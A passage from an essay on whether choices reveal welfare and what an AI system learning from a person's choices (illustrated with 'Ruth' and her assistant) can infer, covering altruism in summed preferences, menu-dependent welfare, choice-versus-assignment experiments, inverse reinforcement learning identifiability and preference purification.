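Choices made for other people cause a further problem when a system adds up several people's preferences. Suppose Ruth and her brother share a household assistant that can spend £200 on either a walking weekend for Ruth or a pottery course for him. The weekend would be worth 6 to Ruth and nothing to him, and the course would be worth 5 to him and nothing to her. (These numbers assume a common scale for both, which choices alone can't supply.) Ruth cares about her brother's good exactly as much as her own,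 while he cares only about his own.

| | Ruth's good | Brother's good | Total good | Ruth's preference | Brother's preference | Sum of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking weekend | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pottery course | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The weekend does more good in total, and Ruth, who weighs both people's interests equally, would choose it. But a system that adds up their satisfied preferences will book the course, which scores 10 to the weekend's 6, because it counts the brother's 5 twice, once in his own preferences and once in hers.

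Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, describes caring about other people as having their welfare enter our preference functions. If we write g for each person's own good and a for the weight that Ruth gives her brother's, the system's total is

$$U_{\text{Ruth}}+U_{\text{brother}}=(g_{\text{Ruth}}+a\,g_{\text{brother}})+g_{\text{brother}}=g_{\text{Ruth}}+(1+a)\,g_{\text{brother}}$$

When a is 1, her brother's good counts twice. If a cousin cared about him as much as Ruth does, it would count three times. A man with many devoted friends would therefore get more from the system than a lonely man with the same needs, even though no one decided that he should. If Ruth disliked her brother enough for a to be −1, his good wouldn't count at all. Harsanyi's rule against counting malice would prevent that, but it wouldn't remove the extra weight that affection adds.

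The designer could try to fix the sum by giving Ruth's preferences a weight of 1 and her brother's a weight of 1 − a, so that the two people's good counts equally. In this example his weight would be zero, so the designer would ignore his preferences and do whatever Ruth wants. That gives the right answer here but would be hard to explain to him. The weighting would also be wrong if Ruth's affection changed or if she misjudged what he enjoys.

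Sometimes the assistant should count a benefit to Ruth as well. Suppose that seeing her brother come home happy from pottery would make her better off by 2, in addition to his own benefit. The course then does 7 units of good and the weekend 6, so the assistant should book the course. Ruth's preferences can be the same in both versions. The 5 points she gives to the course come entirely from commitment in the first version, while in the second, 2 come from sympathy and 3 from commitment. The best use of the £200 depends on this difference, which her choice of the weekend doesn't reveal.

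A learner would have trouble even before that point. Under the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, Ruth prefers the weekend by one point, so she picks it about 73% of the time. A selfish person who would enjoy walking slightly more than paying for someone else's pottery would pick it just as often. The learner can do better by varying the offers. If Ruth picks the course more often when it improves for her brother and nothing changes for her, that is evidence that she gives weight to his good, and it helps the learner estimate a.

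To separate sympathy from commitment, the learner could check whether Ruth pays for help whose results she will never see. If she does, she isn't paying for the pleasure of watching someone benefit, although she may be avoiding the guilt of refusing. The learner could also ask her why she helps, as Sen's remark about introspection and discussion suggests, and treat her answer as fallible.

None of this matters much if the assistant serves only Ruth and its target is to do what she wants. She wants nut-free biscuits for her nephew, so it buys them. It becomes a problem when a designer treats the score for the biscuits as a measure of Ruth's own welfare, or adds it to a score learned from the nephew. A checkout box marked "this is for someone else" would prevent the crudest version of this mistake by recording whose good she had in mind, but it wouldn't show what giving the biscuits was worth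 to her.

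## Can choices reveal welfare if people never make mistakes?

Commitment separates choice from welfare because it gives people an aim other than their own good. Suppose instead that Ruth always aims at her own good, knows all the relevant facts and never makes a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, proved that even then a researcher could record what she picks from every possible menu and still not know which menus she is better off facing.

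The proof relies on the fact that an option can affect a person even if she doesn't take it. Suppose Ruth comes home to a kitchen that contains only an apple. She eats it happily, and her well-being is 7. If there is also a chocolate bar, having to resist it would make the apple less enjoyable, and her well-being would be only 3. If she ate the chocolate, it would be 5. She eats the chocolate, and she is right to, since 5 is more than 3. But she would have been better off if the chocolate hadn't been there.

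Kőszegi and Rabin write c(X) for what a person picks from menu X, and h(x|X) for how well off she is if she picks x from that menu. Her well-being when she faces menu X is then

$$H(X)=h(c(X)\mid X)$$

In Ruth's kitchen, H is 7 for the apple alone and 5 for the apple and chocolate together. A policy or product often changes people's menus, so we need to know H to judge whether it helps them.

Economists usually get from choices to H by making two assumptions. Rationality means that a person picks whatever is best for her, given the menu:

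$$c(X)=\arg\max_{x\in X}h(x\mid X)$$

Menu independence of welfare means that an option is equally good for her whatever else is available:

$$h(x\mid X)=h(x\mid Y)\quad\text{whenever } x \text{ is on both } X \text{ and } Y$$

Ruth is rational but violates menu independence, because the apple is worth 7 to her when offered alone and 3 when offered with the chocolate. If we wrongly assumed that both conditions held, we would conclude from her choice that the chocolate had made her better off.

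Together, the assumptions imply that removing an option Ruth wasn't going to pick never changes what she picks. If removing one does change her pick, her choices show that at least one assumption is false. But consistent choices don't show that menu independence is true. If we start with any scores that fit all her choices and add 100 to every option on just one menu, nothing changes on the other menus. The options on the altered menu stay in the same order, so she still picks the same one, but H for that menu rises by 100. By adding a large enough number, we can make any menu the best one she could face without changing any of her choices.

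Kőszegi and Rabin call this result trivial once stated, and illustrate it with a deliberately absurd case. Someone always chooses cake over a painful early death, but would be best off if death were her only option. Her choices are the same as everyone else's, so we have to rely on common sense about cake and death to conclude that no such person exists.

### When choosing carries a cost

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, apply the argument to feelings such as guilt and pride. If making a choice affects how well off a person is, then choosing an option and having someone else assign it to her are different experiences, and her choices tell us only about the first. They call this the Non-Comparability Problem. One of their models gives a person's welfare when she picks x from the set X of outcomes open to her:

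$$U(X,x)=u(x)-\Big[\max_{y\in X}v(y)-v(x)\Big]$$

Here u(x) is how much she likes the outcome itself, and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The bracketed term is a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous outcome she could have picked.

Suppose Ruth has to divide a prize with a colleague. She can keep it all, which has a u of 10 and a v of 2, or split it equally, which has a u of 6 and a v of 8.

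| What happens | Calculation | Ruth's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses the equal split | 6 − (8 − 8) | 6 |
| Ruth chooses to keep it all | 10 − (8 − 2) | 4 |
| Someone else imposes the equal split | 6 − (8 − 8) | 6 |
| Someone else gives it all to Ruth | 10 − (2 − 2) | 10 |

Ruth splits the prize, because 6 is more than 4. But she would be better off if her manager gave her all of it, because she would have the money without having taken it from anyone. Splitting the prize is still the best thing for her to do once the decision is hers, so she is neither confused nor sacrificing herself for her colleague.

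Anna, unlike Ruth, feels no guilt, but she likes equal splits. Her v is zero for both outcomes, and her u is 14 for the equal split and 12 for keeping everything. Like Ruth, she splits the prize and prefers doing so by two points. Under the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, both women would choose the equal split about 88% of the time, so a system that learned from their choices would give them the same reward function. But if their manager imposed the selfish outcome, Ruth would be four points better off than with an imposed equal split, and Anna would be two points worse off.

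The two women make the same choice because a person in this model always picks the outcome with the highest total of u and v. For both women, the total is 14 for splitting and 12 for keeping everything. More data would give a better estimate of the total, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from liking an outcome and how much from avoiding guilt.

This is also a problem for the Bernheim–Rangel ranking. Ruth never keeps the whole prize when she could split it, so the ranking puts the equal split above the selfish one and implies that a manager who gave her everything would make her worse off. Bernheim's argument about Norman and the salad doesn't apply to Ruth, because she is better off with an outcome she wouldn't choose in any setting.

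### Asking her to choose the menu

Next, we could ask Ruth whether she wants somebody else to decide by offering her three menus: one with only the equal split, one with only the selfish outcome, and one with both. If she would be better off being given everything, she might pick the menu with only the selfish outcome.

In the model above she won't. Choosing a menu is another decision she can feel guilty about, because the penalty depends on every outcome she could have reached, and a different menu would have let her reach the equal split. Picking the selfish menu therefore gives her 4, the same as keeping the money directly, so she picks one of the other menus and gets 6.

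Guilt might instead depend only on the last menu, so that Ruth would feel fine about keeping the money once she had left herself no alternative. Then she would pick the selfish menu and get 10, and her choice would show what we want to know. Researchers rely on an assumption like this when they offer people money to avoid a decision and treat the amount as the cost of facing it. Bernheim and colleagues see little reason to believe it in general. If choosing a dish stirs up feelings, choosing the restaurant or the cuisine might too.

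They also prove that adding more stages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we observe choices of dishes, restaurants and cuisines, and allow that people may have feelings about choosing at every stage. Any ranking of the dishes is then compatible with everything we observe. We can determine the ranking by assuming that people have no feelings about choosing the cuisine. But to test that assumption, we would need to watch them choose between sets of cuisines, and they might have feelings about that choice too.

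Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar difficulty with temptation. Ruth might feel weak if she asked her brother to hide the chocolate, so she never asks. Yet she would be glad to find he had eaten it. She behaves exactly like someone who enjoys having chocolate in the house.

Someone who thinks that choice defines welfare could reply that the selfish outcome is by definition no better for Ruth if she would never choose it. But she rejects *taking* all the money, and her manager is thinking of *giving* it to her. No choice of hers compares being given all of it with being given half, because if she makes the choice, she isn't simply being given the money. So the definition doesn't settle her manager's question unless we also assume that it makes no difference who decides.

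### An experiment on choosing and being assigned

Bernheim and colleagues tested whether it makes a difference, using small sums of money and an online sample of 2,740 people. In seven dictator games, each participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. The more equal option gave the participant $2 and the partner between 50 cents and $2. The less equal option gave the participant between $2.50 and $4 and the partner nothing. When sharing cost the participant $2 and gave the partner 50 cents, 32% chose the more equal option. When it cost 50 cents and gave the partner $2, 83% did.

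In another task, a computer assigned the same divisions, and the partner learned that the participant wasn't responsible. Some participants saw only the division the computer picked, while others also saw the alternative. About half of the participants also played opt-out games, in which they could either play a dictator game or leave with between $3 and $5. If they left, the partner never found out there had been a game.

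After each decision, most participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction it would bring them, both at the time and later. They also rated the options they had turned down. Bernheim and colleagues then worked out from the dictator games how much weight people gave each feeling when choosing. For example, people were less likely to choose an option they expected to feel guilty about, even if they expected it to make them just as happy as the other option.

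With these weights, the researchers could combine any set of ratings into a single measure of welfare, including ratings of outcomes the computer had assigned. To express the measure in dollars, they compared each outcome with money that the computer gave to the participant alone, without mentioning an alternative, so $4 assigned this way is worth $4 by definition. Participants valued the same $4 at only $2.31 on average when they considered taking it and leaving their partner with nothing, instead of taking $2 each.

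The table gives the average gain in welfare, across the seven games, when the computer picked a division instead of the participant.

| Division | Alternative not shown | Alternative shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less equal | $1.03 | $0.76 |
| More equal | $0.37 | $0.17 |

We would expect guilt to produce the gain for less equal divisions. The $0.37 gain for more equal divisions is more surprising, because participants felt prouder of sharing when they made the decision themselves. But they expected to be happier and more satisfied when the computer did it for them. Much of that gain may have come from not knowing the alternative. Participants valued an assigned equal division less if they knew that the computer could have given them more, and when they were shown the alternative, the gain was only $0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain for less equal divisions stayed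 large, so not knowing the alternative can't fully explain the gains.

These are big differences for decisions about a few dollars, but they didn't often reverse the ranking. A planner who relied on the dictator games would overstate the share of people better off with the more equal division by 7% to just over 15%, depending on the game. Ruth's case, in which the imposed selfish outcome is better for her, therefore seems possible but not typical.

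The opt-out games confirmed that choosing a menu itself reduces welfare. Participants got less out of leaving with $4 than out of being assigned $4, though they still preferred leaving to staying and openly taking the $4. Being able to leave also made the dictator game less attractive. In one version, the sums people accepted to leave implied that playing was worth $4.11 to them, compared with an estimated $5.01 when they had to play. A researcher who used the exit payments to measure the value of a chance to share would have underestimated it by 90 cents.

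### Combining choices with reports of feelings

If choices don't reveal how well off people are with different menus, we could ask people directly. Kőszegi and Rabin support this and cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that people likely to be smokers were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. The study compares the same sort of people in two situations, so it bears directly on H. Comparing smokers with non-smokers in one place would be much less informative, because people who make different choices from the same menu probably differ in other ways too.

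Reports of happiness have a difficulty that Bernheim and colleagues call the Aggregation Problem. Suppose Norman has only two feelings that matter, and on a scale where higher is better he scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue. When asked how happy he is, he says 4, an average that gives hunger twice the weight of fatigue. When asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, which gives fatigue twice the weight of hunger. Norman himself hasn't changed between the two questions. His answers differ because of what he takes "happy" and "satisfied" to mean, which is a poor reason to prefer either set of weights when deciding what is good for him.

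Their remedy is to have people report their separate feelings, such as guilt and pride, and to use people's choices to find out how much each feeling matters to them. Norman's choices between a meal and a nap, for instance, would show how much weight he gives hunger relative to fatigue. Researchers can then apply those weights to the feelings he reports when somebody else has decided for him.

The experiment gives some support for not relying on happiness alone. Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped to predict choices even after the researchers controlled for happiness and overall satisfaction. People's answers about happiness gave more weight to pride and less to guilt than their choices did. The weights estimated from the opt-out games also accurately predicted choices in the dictator games, so they seem reasonably stable. Whether people rated their feelings before or after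 choosing made no noticeable difference, which counts against the worry that they adjusted the ratings to justify their choices.

But the remedy needs assumptions that choices can't test either. One is that a given amount of guilt is equally bad for Ruth whoever made the decision. Bernheim and colleagues defend this by assuming that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, so a menu can matter to them only through how it makes them feel. If that is right, a good enough list of feelings will capture everything about the menu that affects welfare.

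Many people will find that hard to accept, because Parfit's traveller and Nozick's experience machine both suggest that people care about more than their own feelings. The method also has trouble with commitment. If Ruth shares the prize because she thinks she owes it to her colleague, and would have shared it even if she felt no guilt, the method can still attribute her choice to the feelings that accompany it and so overestimate how much they matter to her. The hybrid method is therefore an improvement for cases where guilt or pride explains the choice, but it doesn't show that feelings explain every choice.

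### How often does the menu matter?

It usually seems harmless to assume that an option is equally good for someone whatever else is available. When Ruth buys brown bread, the white loaf on the shelf probably doesn't change how good the brown bread is for her. Kőszegi and Rabin accept this, and think economists needn't worry much about the assumption without a specific reason to doubt it. They also think choices are still one of the best sources of evidence about well-being. But they object when economists present their conclusions as if they came from people's choices alone.

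This is a fair answer to anyone who would use the theorem to dismiss choice data altogether. All evidence needs background assumptions, and a thermometer is useful even though its reading can't prove that it is working. But the answer works only if we treat choice as evidence of welfare. If welfare consists in choice, we can't appeal to common sense about bread or chocolate, because we would then be using information about welfare that doesn't come from choice.

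Even when people make no mistakes, their choices may not reveal their welfare if those choices affect others. In experiments, most people would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. Perhaps they mind getting less than the stranger a great deal and would be happier if someone else chose the $10 split for them, but they choose the $11 only because they would feel even worse about costing the stranger $15. Kőszegi and Rabin point to a survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other side got more. Those answers and people's choices could both be accurate, although economists might dismiss the answers because they don't match the choices.

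People also sometimes expect to do worse when someone else decides. In 2025, Bernheim and colleagues asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from a retirement plan, as a way of helping savers control themselves. While 44% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, only 19.3% said so if the government imposed it. People expected to be much angrier about the imposed penalty. In the dictator games, by contrast, participants did better when they didn't make the choice themselves. We therefore can't correct for the effect of choosing by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

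### What changes when an assistant decides

An AI system that learns from Ruth's choices learns from situations in which she chose for herself. If the system then chooses for her, her past choices don't show how that change affects her. Even if it always picked exactly what she would have picked, we wouldn't know whether she was as well off as if she had picked it herself.

For example, suppose Ruth's assistant takes over her pension. When she managed it herself, thinking about old age made her anxious, and she calmed herself by saving a lot. Bernheim and colleagues use a similar case to show that people may choose differently because of what a decision forces them to think about. If the assistant copies her past contributions, it will save as much as she would have. But she no longer has to think about her pension, so she isn't anxious, and she might be better off saving less and spending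 more. She can't show this by making an informed choice about her contributions, because she would have to think about old age to make one.

In other cases, Ruth could lose something when the assistant takes over. She may like choosing her nephew's birthday present, and get little from learning that the assistant has already sent the book she would have bought. A history of well-chosen presents would make the assistant more confident about which book to send, but it wouldn't show whether Ruth wanted the job done for her.

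Handing a decision to an assistant also doesn't make it the same as a decision by a stranger or a computer in an experiment. If Ruth tells her assistant to get her as much of the prize as it can, she may feel just as guilty as if she had taken the money herself. If it does so without being told, she may feel less guilty, or she may feel responsible for having switched it on. (Her colleague's claim to half the prize is a separate reason for the assistant not to take it all, however good that would be for Ruth.)

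The same gap in the evidence affects systems that leave the final choice to the user, because they often decide what she gets to choose from. The television assistant could show Ruth two programmes or two hundred. If she is rational, the assistant can infer from her choice which programme on a given list is best for her, but not which list is better for her to have. Even an offer of information changes the menu. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who would find out when and how she was going to die if she could, but would be happier if it were impossible to know. If a health assistant offered her a prediction, she would accept, even though she would have been better off without the offer.

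A designer could learn more by randomly varying whether the television assistant or Ruth picks the programme each evening. If Ruth then reported how relaxed, bored or irritated she felt, the designer could compare evenings when she picked a programme with evenings when the assistant picked the same one. This comparison would be better evidence than any number of further choices, though the designer would still need to decide how much each feeling should count.

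## Can preferences be separated from mistakes?

Most people make mistakes, so a system that learns from their behaviour has to infer from it both what they want and how well they pursue it.

Working out what a person wants from her choices is hard even if she always chooses perfectly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed person behaves optimally, and found that many different reward functions would make her behaviour optimal. Suppose Ruth picks the crime series over the documentary every evening. Rewards of 1 for the series and 0 for the documentary fit her behaviour, and so do rewards of 100 and 99. A reward of zero for everything fits too, because then no choice is worse than any other. Ng and Russell suggested picking the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must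 lie between 0 and 1, that gives the series 1 and the documentary 0. This rule excludes the zero function only by convention, since Ruth may barely care what she watches.

Some imperfection in an agent's choices helps a learner infer its preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward. They offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. Such an agent sometimes takes worse options, and how often it does so gives information about how much worse they are. Ruth's split of eight evenings to two was informative in the same way under the Boltzmann rule. But this works only if the learner knows what form the imperfection takes.

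### A reward and a planner together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that doesn't know this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases, such as impatience, forgetfulness or a habit of taking the first thing on the screen. Her behaviour in every situation, her policy π, is what the planner makes of the reward:

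$$p(R)=\pi$$

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" assumes that the learner knows a person's policy π completely and can therefore predict everything she will do. The learner still can't work out her reward function R, because any reward function fits her behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

A more troubling pair comes from turning a sensible one upside down. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

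$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A rational person with reward R acts exactly like an anti-rational person with reward −R, who wants the opposite and always chooses what they want least.

Ruth's two programmes show how this works. Under the Boltzmann rule, her odds of four to one fix β times the utility lead of the series at 1.39, but they don't fix the sign of β. It could be −1, which means that she tends to pick the worse option, and then the documentary leads by 1.39:

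$$\exp\big(1\times 1.39\big)=\exp\big((-1)\times(-1.39)\big)=4$$

Adding more programmes doesn't help, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by utility, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. An assistant that accepted the second description would play the documentary every night. If Ruth complained, it could interpret the complaint as approval, because an anti-rational person complains about what she likes. Natural selection can't rule out the second description either, since both versions of Ruth would eat, sleep and avoid traffic in the same way.

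Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large the losses could be. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function that fits Ruth's behaviour but under which the policy does badly. Under that function, the policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

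| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and reproduces her behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

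Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. Each of these three explanations adds very little to that program. Reversing a sensible explanation also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ruth wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation will be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture, supported by examples, and admit that simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character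 stood for the sensible explanation, but only if she already knew what that explanation was.

They compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison suits the word "mistake", which implies a standard, better than it suits "want", because whether Ruth wants to watch the documentary is a fact about her. That fact is hard to infer from how she spends her evenings, since different combinations of wants and habits would lead to the same behavior.

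### What a learner has to assume

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One that hardly anyone would object to is that people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't. In the Boltzmann rule, this means that β can't be negative, which rules out the anti-rational Ruth.

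Biases need more specific assumptions. Ruth often takes whatever comes first on the screen, so if the assistant has always listed the series first, her odds of four to one combine how much she likes the series with the effect of its position, and no number of further evenings with the same list will separate them. So the engineer starts to vary the order. When the documentary comes first, Ruth picks each programme half the time. If β is 1, d is the utility lead of the series and b is the boost from being listed first, then

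$$d+b=\ln 4=1.39,\qquad d-b=\ln 1=0$$

Both d and b are therefore about 0.69. Without the effect of position, Ruth would pick the series about 67% of the time, rather than 80%.

Varying the order gave the engineer better data and corrected an error. But the engineer also assumed that b isn't part of what Ruth wants, and the equations would be the same if it were. If she takes the first title because she dislikes scrolling, the boost reflects a small benefit to her, and removing it would be a mistake.

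Knowing what a person believes can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, so they show their hands and the better one takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. These aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we knew whether she expected to win, we would know which aim she had.

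Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we might learn what she wants by looking at how she reaches her decision. If she uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning, and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. With a computer program, we might be able to read this from the code, as long as the variable names mean what they seem to mean. With a person, we would have to work out which brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

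Asking Ruth what she wants would be easier, and her answers would help, but we would have to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. They conclude that we can't just adopt a person's own view of how rational she is. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to ignore what she says. The assumption that Ruth usually tells the truth about what she wants can help us interpret thousands of different choices, while an assumption about how list position affects her helps only when she chooses from a list.

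### Inferring a gambler's mistakes

With modest assumptions, a person's choices can sometimes reveal both her mistakes and her preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, in which a gambler chooses between two bets on the next flip of a coin. They assume that she prefers more money to less, and that how the coin lands doesn't change what money is worth to her.

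| What she has just seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| No flips | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |

With a fair coin, the bet she chooses after three heads gives her an even chance of $120 or $85. The bet she rejects gives her an even chance of $120 or $90, which is better however she feels about risk. Her choice makes sense only if she thinks tails is more likely. If she values each extra dollar equally, she must believe the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and when she has seen no flips she makes neither error. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due".

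Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to learn what else she likes. Suppose that after three heads she is offered two bets. One gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and the other gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She takes the smaller bet because she expects tails, so she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples. If we assumed that she understood coins, she would seem to be giving up a piece of fruit for nothing. After three tails, she again takes whichever bet gives four oranges on the side she expects. She therefore likes oranges more, and would choose them in a shop, where there are no coin flips to predict. Kőszegi and Rabin say that her behaviour reveals her preferences even though it doesn't carry them out.

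The mistake also affects which menu is better for her. After three heads, her choice from the first menu has an expected value of $102.50. Suppose a second menu let her bet on a new coin, with the lower prize in each bet cut by a dollar. She would then choose $120 on heads and $89 on tails, worth $104.50 on average. She does better with the second menu despite its smaller prizes, but she might well pick the first if given the choice.

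An economist who didn't want to attribute a mistake to the gambler could say that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that some rational model can always reproduce both the behaviour and the conclusions about welfare. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do in new situations. Their argument differs from the appeal to simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann ruled out, because it compares two theories that both assume she likes money. A theory that she hates money and is bad at avoiding it could predict her bets just as well, and only the assumption that she likes money excludes it.

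The method works best when the error concerns a fact that we can check, such as the odds on a coin. Kőszegi and Rabin also discuss people who move to a richer neighbourhood and become less happy because they now compare themselves with their new neighbours. These people may have mistakenly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Or they may have foreseen the envy and moved anyway, because letting envy decide where they lived would have bothered them more. The move looks the same either way, and knowing that people like money and prefer less envy doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

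### People who are still learning

Another possible assumption is that mistakes fade with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two versions of it in their work on people who are still learning what they like. In both, an observer sees what the learner does but not the rewards she receives.

The first version assumes only that the learner is "no-regret". Her regret after T choices is the difference between the total reward of the best single option, taken every time, and what she actually got:

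$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R^*(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}R^*(a_t)$$

Here R\* is her true reward and $a_t$ is her choice at step t. She is no-regret if her regret divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever pattern her early mistakes follow.

The observer can then find a good option simply by assuming that the learner's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret from following this rule is at most one unit more than the learner's. A similar guarantee holds when the learner moves between different situations and the observer remembers her last choice in each.

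Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't also learn the rewards themselves by imagining a learner who takes the same option every time. She has no regret if that option is the only one worth anything, or if all the options are equally good. She behaves the same way in both cases, so any method of estimating rewards will have a total error that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found for perfect behaviour therefore returns as soon as the learner settles on one option. The observer also can't reliably estimate how often a Boltzmann chooser with her rewards would pick each option.

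The second version assumes that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule throughout, using her current estimate of each reward, and that her estimates approach the truth. She never stops trying worse options, so her choices keep giving information about them. The observer can turn the share of choices that each option has received, p(a), into an estimated reward:

$$R(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p(a)-\text{average of }\ln p\text{ over all options}\Big)$$

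This makes the rewards sum to zero. With β set to 1, Ruth's shares of 80% and 20% give the series a reward of 0.69 and the documentary a reward of −0.69. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option, and is weak when she takes some options very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't proved, that an observer can predict a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than the square root of time.

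Both versions exclude the anti-rational Ruth and anyone whose mistakes are permanent, such as a gambler who still believes at eighty that tails is due. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate every reward exactly.

### Is there a preference beneath the mistakes?

All of these methods assume that a person has definite preferences which her mistakes obscure. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt this. They think economists who try to correct people's preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. Psychologists have no evidence of such an agent. Anyone who assumes one exists would also have to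 explain how it reasoned its way to a consistent ranking of everything, because rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as error does.

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, so the way the experimenters put the question seems a poor reason to value the mug differently. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

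Infante and colleagues ask what would happen if we removed every error from a person's reasoning. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those considerations don't settle which is better, he may feel drawn, like Joe, to whatever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, he would have to invent one, and it would be no evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

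They also criticise economists who treat any departure from expected utility theory as a false belief. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, these choices imply

$$0.11\,u(\$500{,}000)>0.10\,u(\$2.5\text{m})\quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,u(\$2.5\text{m})>0.11\,u(\$500{,}000)$$

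which can't both be true. One proposed correction treats people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter told them the probabilities, and if we asked them how likely the 1% outcome was, they would presumably say 1%.

This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether anything outside the person's own judgement fixes the right answer. If we asked Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler about the next flip, she would probably say that tails was more likely, and she would be wrong. We can identify her error whatever we think about inner agents. Infante and colleagues accept that shoppers make mistakes when they pay more than they need to for the same electricity. Their objection applies to cases like the mug and the cake, where there is no such outside standard.

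Hausman replies that we can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge as soon as it is over. Given everything else she thinks and feels, we can say that she would prefer fruit if she were rational, without claiming that some part of her mind has already reached that conclusion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their answer to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

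I think the best version of this reply treats correction as making a person's attitudes consistent while changing as little as possible.

That version doesn't require finding a hidden ranking in the woman's mind. Her concern for her health, her beliefs about sugar and her regret are consistent with one another, and only the binge conflicts with them. In the mug case, however, students could become consistent by raising the lower price or lowering the higher one, and neither change is obviously smaller. So the reply defines a corrected preference but doesn't ensure that a person has only one.

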